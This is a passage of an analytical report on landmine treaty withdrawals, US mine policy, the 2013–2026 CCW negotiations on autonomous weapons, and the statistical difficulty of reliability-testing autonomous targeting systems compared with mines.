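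Thailand said it neither used nor stocked the type of mine found. A British mine expert who examined pictures of the mines thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. He dismissed Cambodia's suggestion that floods had made old mines look new, because water could not clean a mine and then rebury it neatly. Even so, Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition attributes the mine use in the border area to unconfirmed actors. Under the ban, a mine's type and age were enough to show that somebody had broken a rule, but the treaty's experts would have had to visit the border to help determine who.

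### American policy by memorandum

The United States belongs to the protocol but not to the ban, so it can change most of its other limits on mines on its own. The Trump administration's 2020 policy required every American landmine to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a backup that would deactivate it. The Biden administration added much tighter limits in June 2022. It committed not to produce, buy or export antipersonnel mines, not to use them outside Korea, and not to help anyone else do what the ban forbids.

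The administration kept that last promise for less than two and a half years. On 20 November 2024 it announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced another shipment. It did not disclose the types or quantities. Apart from these shipments, the United States had refrained from transferring mines that the ban prohibits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

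In January 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted pictures of soldiers handling American M692 artillery shells, which scatter ADAM mines, the type whose dud count in Kuwait is disputed. Russian channels later showed ADAM mines on the ground, reportedly in the Kursk and Kharkiv regions. The pictures cannot show how many of the mines failed, but Ukraine broke the mine ban treaty by accepting them, whatever their failure rate.

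On 2 December 2025 the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War (2025), replaced the Biden rules with an interim policy that has no geographic limits. Regional commanders can approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and must inform the secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. The armed forces may again develop and buy antipersonnel mines, and may destroy existing ones only if they are inoperable or unsafe.

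The 30-day rule remains. It is stricter than the protocol in one respect, because it covers antitank mines and mines inside fenced fields as well as scattered antipersonnel ones. But the memorandum sets no maximum failure rate of its own. Scattered antipersonnel mines must comply with the protocol, including its maximum failure rates, while antitank mines need only be "designed and constructed" to destroy themselves in time. The memorandum orders a "robust" programme to monitor the reliability of stored mines but has no provision on publishing the results.

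It also asked officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. The interim rules stay in force until the secretary signs a new policy.

### Gator mines near Shiraz

In March 2026 the United States apparently scattered Gator antitank mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz. Gator is an American system, which suggests that American aircraft dropped the mines. But the mines on the ground are not enough by themselves to establish how many fell, whether their timers worked, or whether antipersonnel mines fell with them, as one would expect from a standard Gator container.

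Hardly any international limit on reliability applied. The Mine Ban Treaty does not bind the United States, and neither treaty sets a failure rate for antitank mines. The protocol requires parties to fit scattered antitank mines with timers where feasible, but it is doubtful that this duty applied in a war with Iran. Iran has not joined the CCW, and when a belligerent is not a party, the convention binds its parties only towards each other. The general laws of war still applied, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

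The clearest limit was therefore the 30-day rule in the American interim policy, unless a permanent policy had replaced it by then. A Gator's longest timer setting is 15 days, so the mine complies by design. An intact mine would not suggest a fault in the first two weeks but would a month later, although it might never have armed. An Iranian who wanted to complain would have no treaty procedure to use.

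### Where people were hurt

Landmines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured; it is unclear whether the other 44 were killed or injured. About 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians.

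| Place | Casualties in 2025 | Share of the total | Treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 1,891 | 27% | Neither |
| Syria | 1,602 | 23% | Neither |
| Ukraine | 275 (preliminary) | 4% | Both, with the ban "suspended" since July |
| All other places | About 3,160 | 46% | Mixed |

Almost none of these casualties can be due to the five withdrawals. The Baltic states left the ban only in the last few days of 2025, and Finland and Poland were still bound by it. Ukraine is the only country in the table that tried to set either treaty aside, and its share of the casualties is small. The Ukrainian figure comes from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) and may well be too low. The same data showed 745 casualties for Myanmar, well under half the final count. The Ukrainian figure also does not separate people hurt by Ukraine's mines from those hurt by Russia's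 mines or by unexploded shells.

Half of the recorded casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which had accepted neither the standard nor the ban. Myanmar's army and the groups fighting it both lay mines, and the army has forced villagers to walk ahead of its troops through mined areas. ABC News reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than 50 per cent after the Assad government fell and civilians returned, so much of the harm came from explosives already there.

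A more worrying trend for both treaties is that casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011, according to Landmine Monitor. Improvised mines still caused more casualties (2,077), but the main users of factory-made mines are armies, which the treaties were supposed to control.

### Did the ban fail?

There is a strong case that the landmine ban failed along Russia's border, where it was needed. Seven countries that joined the ban border Russia and have condemned its use of mines in Ukraine. Five have left and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, so only Norway still accepts the ban in full. If countries abandon the ban when they feel threatened, it does little for civilians in the wars those countries fear. Ukraine is the worst case, because it still had more than three million old mines after its deadline for destroying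 them and then needed weapons.

Norway's decision suggests that bordering Russia does not by itself lead a state to leave the treaty, and the Latvian and Estonian assessments suggest that the mines' military value was less obvious than the ministers implied. The departures had little effect on the treaty's size, which went from 166 parties in December 2025 to 162 a year later, as the five states left and Lebanon joined. No government outside Russia's neighbourhood has yet followed them.

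The five governments left the ban publicly, as its defenders point out. Each went through its parliament, gave its reasons to the other parties and waited six months, during which anyone could object. At least 22 states did, along with more than 100 Nobel laureates and about 80,000 people who signed a petition. Defenders also say that leaving was damaging, but the political consequences were limited. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines itself called the reaction of other parties "relatively muted", and nobody imposed a penalty. The practical obstacle was probably larger, since countries that had given up their stocks and production could not mine a border on the day they left.

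The protocol had no comparable crisis, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because a government has little reason to leave an agreement that restricts it so little. Russia could lay mines across Ukraine without leaving the protocol, because it permits antipersonnel mines and its parties have no inspectors to send. The United States changed its own policy twice in under four years without changing its treaty obligations.

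The five countries that left the ban may now provide the best trial of the standard so far. They are democracies with capable engineers, and they plan to buy or make new mines under limits they have already accepted. Although the protocol does not require it, they could publish how many mines they test from each batch, in what ground and weather, and how many fail.

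## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

While five countries were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree on rules for weapons that choose their own targets. They met under the CCW, whose parties had set failure rates for mines in 1996 but could not agree on cluster munitions in 2011. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in each of the next three years, and in 2016 a review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2026 the talks had produced an agreed description of the weapon and a list of possible rules, but nothing legally binding.

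### Three positions

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that began work in 2013, originally wanted to ban all fully autonomous weapons before armies fielded them. It objects mainly on moral grounds, arguing that a machine that kills whoever matches a pattern treats people as objects, even if it never hits the wrong person. Lowering the failure rate therefore would not answer the objection. Campaigners also worry about who would be held responsible. If a drone targets a family car by itself, a court may find it hard to convict either the commander, who did not choose the car, or the programmer, who knew nothing about it.

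A full ban would also cover the missile-defence guns that navies already have, and hardly anyone objects morally to shooting down a missile. Partly for this reason, the campaign now asks for bans on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest.

Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, and the ICRC has set out one of the most detailed versions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank is much less likely than a bus to stop being a lawful target before a drone finds it. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the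 afternoon it may be full of commuters.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, since some of them may be civilians and others may be wounded or surrendering. It also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons. A sensor that recognised surrender better than a frightened young soldier does would weaken the first concern but not the second, which it might strengthen by making the weapon more attractive to a repressive government.

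Russia, the United States and some others prefer to rely on existing law. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons have large advantages that can reduce harm, and that states should decide for themselves how humans control these weapons. The United States favours voluntary norms. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one a year earlier, and objected to the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

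Most governments at the November 2026 conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist, a legal news site. Austria had warned in September that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia's claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians is about performance and may be right, but its delegate offered no test results. Relying on existing law also leaves each state to judge its own weapons. Türkiye, which opposes a binding treaty, insisted that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring it to share source code or training data. Without these or independent tests, outsiders can hardly check a state's judgment.

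Supporters of existing law have a good point about the first tier. A weapon whose effects nobody can limit is already illegal, so a treaty that only repeated this would add little. The ICRC concedes this when it asks for its two further rules, on targeting people and on military objectives, so that the text "does not merely restate" the law.

### The text of 4 September 2026

The last Review Conference, in 2021, ended without a decision to negotiate. The United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the opponents (Kahn 2021, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*). Two years later the parties told the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments discuss possible rules without committing to a treaty.

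The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it over two and a half years. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 countries in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's 128.

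The draft became weaker as its support grew. On 3 September 2026 the chair deleted a paragraph that covered manufacturing and other matters. He explained, in the transcript published in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but did not block the text. The next evening he suspended the meeting and stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that allowed the group to finish after midnight and still date its report 4 September.

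Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on further cuts to the text. The expert group removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The table sorts the main provisions by kind of rule and shows what happened to each.

| Provision | Kind of rule | What happened to it |
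|---|---|---|
| No use of systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires | A ban in form, a performance standard in practice | The adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the laws of war |
| Paragraph covering manufacturing | Ban | Deleted on 3 September |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Ban | Not in the July draft, and not among the changes the chair announced on 3 September |
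| Targets must be military by nature | Use restriction | Removed before the July draft |
| Human judgement and control over use | Use restriction | Kept, after changes to the wording |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Performance standard without numbers | Deleted |
| People can understand the weapon's use and expected effects | A very loose performance standard | Kept |
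| Legal reviews, responsibility and accountability | Procedural duties | Kept |

Although the first provision looks like a ban, it is closer to a limit on failure rates, except that it specifies no number and no test. To decide whether a weapon is forbidden, somebody has to find out how predictable its effects are in the places where an army will use it. Finding the weapon in a warehouse would not be enough, as it is under the ban on antipersonnel mines.

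The July draft had gone further, requiring that a weapon identify, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms in this part of the draft were agreed concepts in the laws of war or had a shared meaning. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to qualify "predictable" and "explainable" with a word such as "adequately", because these terms have separate technical meanings. It also asked the chair to restore "realistic" to the paragraph on testing.

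The requirement that survived in the chair's summary is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapon in different circumstances. This is much weaker than requiring the weapon to be reliable, which engineers can measure. A commander may understand that his drone mistakes one lorry in ten for a tank, and the drone could still meet the requirement.

The ICRC traces the words the group deleted to the general prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. They did not come directly from the mine protocol, and they resembled the 1980 rule that a scattered mine should have an "effective" neutralizing mechanism more than the 1996 failure rates. The chair's and Human Rights Watch's summaries of the adopted text do not mention self-destruction. The nearest equivalent is a time limit. The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the targets, duration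 and scope of such weapons' operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. A small drone with a weak battery meets a time limit automatically, but an underwater vehicle that waits on the seabed for a ship does not.

The closest parallel to mine law is a paragraph that the ICRC wanted to add. It would have prohibited systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is almost the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. The paragraph covered weapons "designed or used" in this way, so a government could not defend itself by pointing only to the designer's intent. This wording avoided repeating the dispute over sensitive antivehicle mines, perhaps because the ICRC had learned from it.

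Governments also disagree about how much the adopted text requires of them. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has, according to a United Nations transcript. It added that human control need not mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

In 2017 governments disagreed about whether autonomous weapons existed yet. France and Italy counted only future technology, while Egypt thought the term could include existing systems, according to Reaching Critical Will. Britain meant a machine "able to understand a high level of intent" and work out how to achieve it. No weapon at the time could do that, so a ban using Britain's definition would not have required it to give up any existing weapon.

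The American definition is broader. The Pentagon's directive covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In November 2024 the expert group provisionally agreed on similar wording, for systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By December 2025 the draft read "identify, select, and engage" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The new version requires all three abilities, whereas a system could meet the old one with two. A government could argue that a pressure mine falls outside the new version, because a mine reacts to weight and does not identify anything. The meaning of "select" is also uncertain, and is the subject of a paper by Sari (2026). If a commander orders a drone to attack tanks and the drone finds one, arguably both helped select the target.

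On the last evening, the chair tried to settle part of this by putting on record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. It does not matter what the designer built the system for or what its primary function is. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them.

He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they specify only a category and the weapon determines which objects belong to it. Suppose a gun crew spots a column of tanks and fires sensor-fuzed shells at it, of the kind that the cluster munitions convention permits if they meet its five criteria. The exception seems to apply because the crew has chosen the group. If the crew fires the same shells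 into a forest where there may be tanks, the exception does not apply, because the shells select the targets. But the chair had said that capability also governs the manner of engagement, and these shells are capable of engaging targets in either way. On that reading, they are autonomous weapons even when the crew can see the column.

The description is provisional. Türkiye pointed out that, under the text, it is "without prejudice to future understandings", so governments can reopen the question when they start work on an instrument.

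### Blinding lasers as a precedent

People who want a ban often cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties adopted in October 1995, before such weapons were widely used. The protocol prohibits armies from using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether as their only combat function or one of several. It also prohibits transfers, but not production or possession. Armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, because the protocol exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate use.

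The protocol treats a loss of sight as seriously disabling if the victim's visual acuity is below 20/200 with both eyes, which roughly means having to stand 20 feet away to read what a healthy eye can read at 200. This threshold describes the injury, and a government does not have to measure how often a laser blinds people to know that the weapon is banned.

Supporters of new rules cite the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that the CCW's members can ban a weapon early and by consensus, without giving up the rest of the technology. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued against the comparison in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent for a Ban on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers because they had other ways to do the same job, whereas autonomy promises faster reactions and weapons that still work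 when an enemy jams the radio link. Sean Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) also lists military effectiveness among the traits that affect whether a weapon can be regulated. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, adds in *Army of None* (2018) that it also matters how horrible people find the weapon and how many countries have to cooperate.

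By these tests, autonomous weapons are much harder to ban than blinding lasers. Jamming in Ukraine has probably made a ban harder still, because a drone that can finish an attack alone is more useful to an army that keeps losing contact with its drones. But the objection applies mainly to a full ban. Scharre himself lists a narrower option, a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which would still allow missile defences, much as the laser protocol still allowed rangefinders.

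The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that campaigners had copied their strategy from the campaigns against mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They thought it was a poor fit because autonomy is a function of weapons rather than a kind of weapon, and recommended that the campaign focus on human control instead. The September 2026 text partly follows this advice, because its main surviving demand is for human judgement and control.

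### A weapon with two modes

A small attack drone might have two settings. In the first, a pilot watches the video and approves each strike. In the second, the drone searches an area and attacks anything its software classifies as a military vehicle. A soldier changes the setting in a menu, and the drone looks the same in both.

| What the ban depends on | Is the drone banned while a pilot controls it? | Evidence an outsider would need |
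|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the design | Perhaps not, if the maker calls the second mode a back-up against jamming | Design documents and orders |
| What the drone can do | Yes | A working drone with its software |
| How an army uses it | No | Flight records from the attack |
| Whether it targets people | Not on this software | The target-recognition software |

The expert group had good reason to reject a definition based on purpose, like the one for blinding lasers. A laser's power, wavelength and aiming equipment give an expert physical clues about its purpose, but the drone needs the same camera, motor and warhead in either mode. The manufacturer could describe the autonomous mode in any way that suited its customer.

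A test based on capability is harder to evade, because it covers the drone even if nobody selects its autonomous mode. But it is too broad for a ban, since it would also prohibit missile-defence guns. It is better suited to deciding which weapons a set of rules applies to. It also raises a question that did not arise with mines. If a manufacturer deletes the autonomous mode before an inspection and reinstalls it a week later, was the drone capable of attacking by itself in between? Some makers of diesel engines cheated in a similar way, with software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

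A ban that depends on how a weapon is used avoids both problems but loses most of the advantage of a ban. Someone who photographs the wreckage can identify the model of drone, but not whether it was in autonomous mode. The army holds any flight records and can easily say that a pilot approved the strike.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be narrower and somewhat easier to enforce. Software that recognises human figures and directs a weapon at them would be fairly direct evidence of a violation, if investigators could recover and read it. However, a system that complies with the ban may also need to recognise people in order to avoid them. The ban would also face an old problem with antivehicle mines. A drone that targets pickup trucks still kills the people inside, and in many wars those trucks carry farmers as often as fighters.

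### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their text and decide, by consensus, how to continue. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested a slower plan, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

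The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, and Russia held up the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026; Løvold). A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But by Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed words, around all the operative parts of the proposal. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" an "instrument or instruments" rather than negotiate a protocol.

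The majority made more concessions during the last night. According to Løvold, the proposal was weakened from a protocol to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday it still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account comes from conversations in the corridors. But *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the same outcome.

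The final mandate tells the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument, and the group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is over. Russia made the most visible objections, but Jurist reports that the United States also opposed committing to binding rules. China's position was less clear, since its call in September for a "mutually acceptable mandate" committed it to very little.

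Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but acknowledged that people could view it negatively. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The critics are right about the wording. After three years of formulating elements of an instrument by consensus, the parties are now to elaborate an instrument, again by consensus. The new mandate is an advance only if Russia and the United States become more willing to accept binding rules by 2028, and neither has given any sign of that.

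Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with mines in 1997. They would start with more support than Canada had when it made its proposal in 1996. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to a binding instrument, while about 50 publicly favoured a complete mine ban in 1996. But they agree less on what to prohibit. The governments that negotiated the mine treaty in Oslo had already endorsed a comprehensive ban on one recognisable weapon, while the 98 include states that may want quite different rules. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, as they did with mines.

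## Testing autonomous weapons and driverless cars, 2012–2026

The United States has had a rule on testing autonomous weapons since 2012, but it sets no maximum failure rate. In Geneva, diplomats deleted reliability from their text on these weapons in September 2026. Failure rates are much harder to test for a weapon that has to recognise its targets than for a mine. Driverless cars also have to perceive and decide, but regulators can measure their performance because the cars are on the road every day.

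### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the original version of the American rule, required "rigorous" testing of a weapon's hardware and software. It also required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes that the Pentagon kept this phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023.

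The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a person need not approve each strike. It also quotes an American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ from one weapon or battlefield to another. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons.

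The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt from review if an operator supervises them. The directive does not apply to mines, so an American version of the POM-3, the Russian mine that recognises footsteps, would not need the review.

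The directive defines failure broadly, including human error, jamming and decoys as well as broken parts, whereas the mine protocol counts only mines that stay active too long. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The reference to the mission is sensible, because a drone could otherwise meet the standard by never firing. The directive requires an under secretary to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not specify them. The Pentagon has published failure rates for its mines, including the 2020 figure of six in a million, but the directive does not require it to publish any for autonomous weapons.

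### Who checks

The Pentagon checks its own weapons. Its director of operational test and evaluation, who is separate from the offices that buy them, oversees standards for realistic tests and judges whether the main programmes have met those standards. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any waiver, and of any change to the directive within 30 days. It must also report to them each year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. As of March 2026, however, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many have gone through the review or how many failed it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an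 inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum sets no numerical limit for reliability, but its definition of reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions" would be a good basis for one.

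Five days later, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would also categorically ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill would give more work to the test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

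Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), proposed in the U.S. Senate, is closer to a performance standard. The director of testing would have to certify an autonomous weapon before the armed forces could field it for use without human supervision. Within 18 months, the director would also have to publish test standards with benchmarks for reliability. Outsiders could then see the benchmarks, but not necessarily a weapon's test results. Congress would receive classified briefings on trends in failures.

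The committee included much of Kelly's bill in its draft, but the House of Representatives passed a version that leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-September, Congress was about to reconcile the two, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and conduct.

### One in a thousand of what?

If a government allowed only attack drones that made no more than one wrongful attack in 1,000, testers would first have to decide what counts as a trial. By the formula used earlier for mines, they would then need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone met the standard.

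A mine gives one result, when its time runs out, but a drone might pass 50 civilian vehicles on one flight and could wrongly attack any of them. A limit of one error in a thousand could therefore apply to each vehicle or to each flight. A drone that only just met the per-vehicle limit would attack a civilian vehicle on about one flight in 20. To meet the per-flight limit, its error rate for each vehicle would have to be about 50 times lower, so a manufacturer would prefer the per-vehicle limit.

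Testers also need to know which attacks are wrongful. A physical test can show whether a mine still works after 120 days, but whether a drone should have attacked an army lorry parked outside a clinic depends on the importance of the lorry, the number of people in the clinic and what the commander knew. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A test could count only obvious mistakes, such as an attack on an ambulance, but the measured rate would then leave out the hardest cases.

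A drone's test results also depend on the confidence threshold that engineers set for an attack. A higher threshold reduces wrongful attacks but lets more real targets escape. If the drone passes its test at a high threshold and the army later lowers the threshold, perhaps in the middle of a war, the measured error rate no longer applies.

Some parts of the drone are easier to test. Engineers can run a pass-or-fail test on a timer that ends the search after 30 minutes, much as they would on the timer in a mine. A limit on the search area is almost as simple to test, unless jamming makes the drone lose its position. The directive calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI parts of the weapon. A government could therefore set a maximum failure rate for the timer long before it had a credible one for target recognition.

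### From 3,000 trials to millions

The 3,000 trials cover one set of conditions. A drone that reliably recognises tanks in a desert may mistake a tractor for a tank in a foggy forest. The table shows how the number of trials grows if testers want to demonstrate the same limit in every combination of a few simple conditions.

| What the testers add | Cases | Combinations | Trials needed, with no failures |
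|---|---|---|---|
| One place, in clear weather, by day | 1 | 1 | 2,995 |
| Terrain (desert, forest, farmland, town) | 4 | 4 | 11,980 |
| Weather (clear, rain, fog) | 3 | 12 | 35,940 |
| Light (day, night) | 2 | 24 | 71,880 |
| Enemy deception (none, decoys, jamming) | 3 | 72 | 215,640 |
| Monthly software versions for a year | 12 | 864 | 2,587,680 |

Even without deception or software updates, this is more than the 67,000 self-destructing mines the Pentagon tested over 14 years. The categories are also crude, because a drone that works in a Kansas town may not recognise the buses in Kharkiv.

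A statistician could reasonably object that testers don't need to fill the whole table. If rain affects the camera in the same way in a town as in a forest, results from one place help predict performance in the other. Testers could also spread 3,000 trials over all 72 combinations in the proportions they expect in war, which would be enough to support a limit on the average failure rate.

A drone can meet a limit on its average failure rate and still be dangerous in some conditions. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per cent and the drone operates in 72 equally common combinations of conditions. If it never makes a mistake in 71 of them but attacks a civilian vehicle one time in 20 in foggy forests, its average failure rate is about 0.07 per cent, which meets the limit. Its failure rate in foggy forests is 50 times the limit. A commander would need to know this to keep the drone away from foggy forests,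 so a useful standard would require results for separate conditions as well as the average.

Software updates create a different problem because they change the weapon itself. The Pentagon's directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Without this ability, the armed forces could not correct mistakes they discovered. But every correction produces software that the earlier trials did not cover. For example, an update that makes a drone ignore one type of decoy may also make it worse at recognising ambulances.

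The directive deals with this by requiring further tests after changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Kelly's bill would require retesting after "any significant software update". Under both, someone has to judge whether a change is large enough to trigger the requirement, and an army that needs a fix for a new jammer within a week has a strong reason to call the update minor.

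The number of combinations would increase again if the rule covered software that commands many weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without an operator. The argument is sound, because it makes little difference to the people attacked whether the drone or a distant server selected them. But Ukraine alone uses about 400 types of drones, and software that performs well with one type of camera may perform badly with another.

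### An enemy who learns

Testing a larger sample does not help if the enemy then changes the conditions, because the formula works only while conditions stay similar to those in the test. Mud and snow can make a mine less reliable, but an enemy can study a weapon to find its weaknesses.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes an American test of a system that detected people. Engineers spent six days improving it while Marines walked in front of it. The Marines then tried to reach it without being recognised, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had worked well on people who walked normally, so it would have received an excellent score in a large test with walking people.

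The same weakness could cause attacks on civilians. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 2,000, half the permitted rate. An enemy that wants to waste the drones then discovers that they attack a bus half the time if it has a heated metal plate on its roof. If one civilian vehicle in 100 carries such a plate, the overall rate rises to about 0.55 per cent, more than five times the limit, even though the drone has not changed and the original test was accurate at the time.

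If a government published the test conditions in which a drone performed badly, outsiders could more easily judge whether an army used it responsibly, but the enemy would also learn where to hide. The government could publish only the drone's average failure rate, but outsiders would learn little from it without knowing the mix of test conditions. Governments had a much weaker excuse for secrecy about mine failure rates, because an enemy gains little by knowing that one timer in 1,000 fails.

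### What simulation can replace

Simulation can replace much of the repeated testing. A computer can show the software millions of artificial street scenes overnight, vary the fog and the sun's position, and repeat everything after an update. Under the directive, testers should use such tools "whenever feasible" to check that changes have not damaged a weapon's safety features. Testers can also replay recordings from real flights, but 1,000 images of the same bus are not 1,000 independent trials. Mines from the same shell in Kuwait were not independent trials either.

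A simulated failure rate is only as accurate as the simulated world. If the simulated fog is too thin, the drone will look safer than it is, however many times the simulation is run. Live trials are therefore still needed to check the simulator, though fewer of them. Suppose a simulation gives a failure rate of one in 1,000 but the true rate is one in 100. About 300 live trials would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, which would suggest that the simulation might be too optimistic. Checking all 72 combinations this way would take about 21,500 live trials instead of 215,640. These trials would probably catch errors of that size, but they would not establish that the drone meets the limit.

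A simulator cannot include a trick that nobody has thought of. Testers can hire people to look for such tricks, and Kelly's bill would require an independent team to attack each weapon with jamming and false signals before certification. These attacks would probably reveal more weaknesses than thousands of routine flights. But they would not show how often the weapon would fail in a war, because the team chooses its attacks rather than taking a random sample of those the weapon would face.

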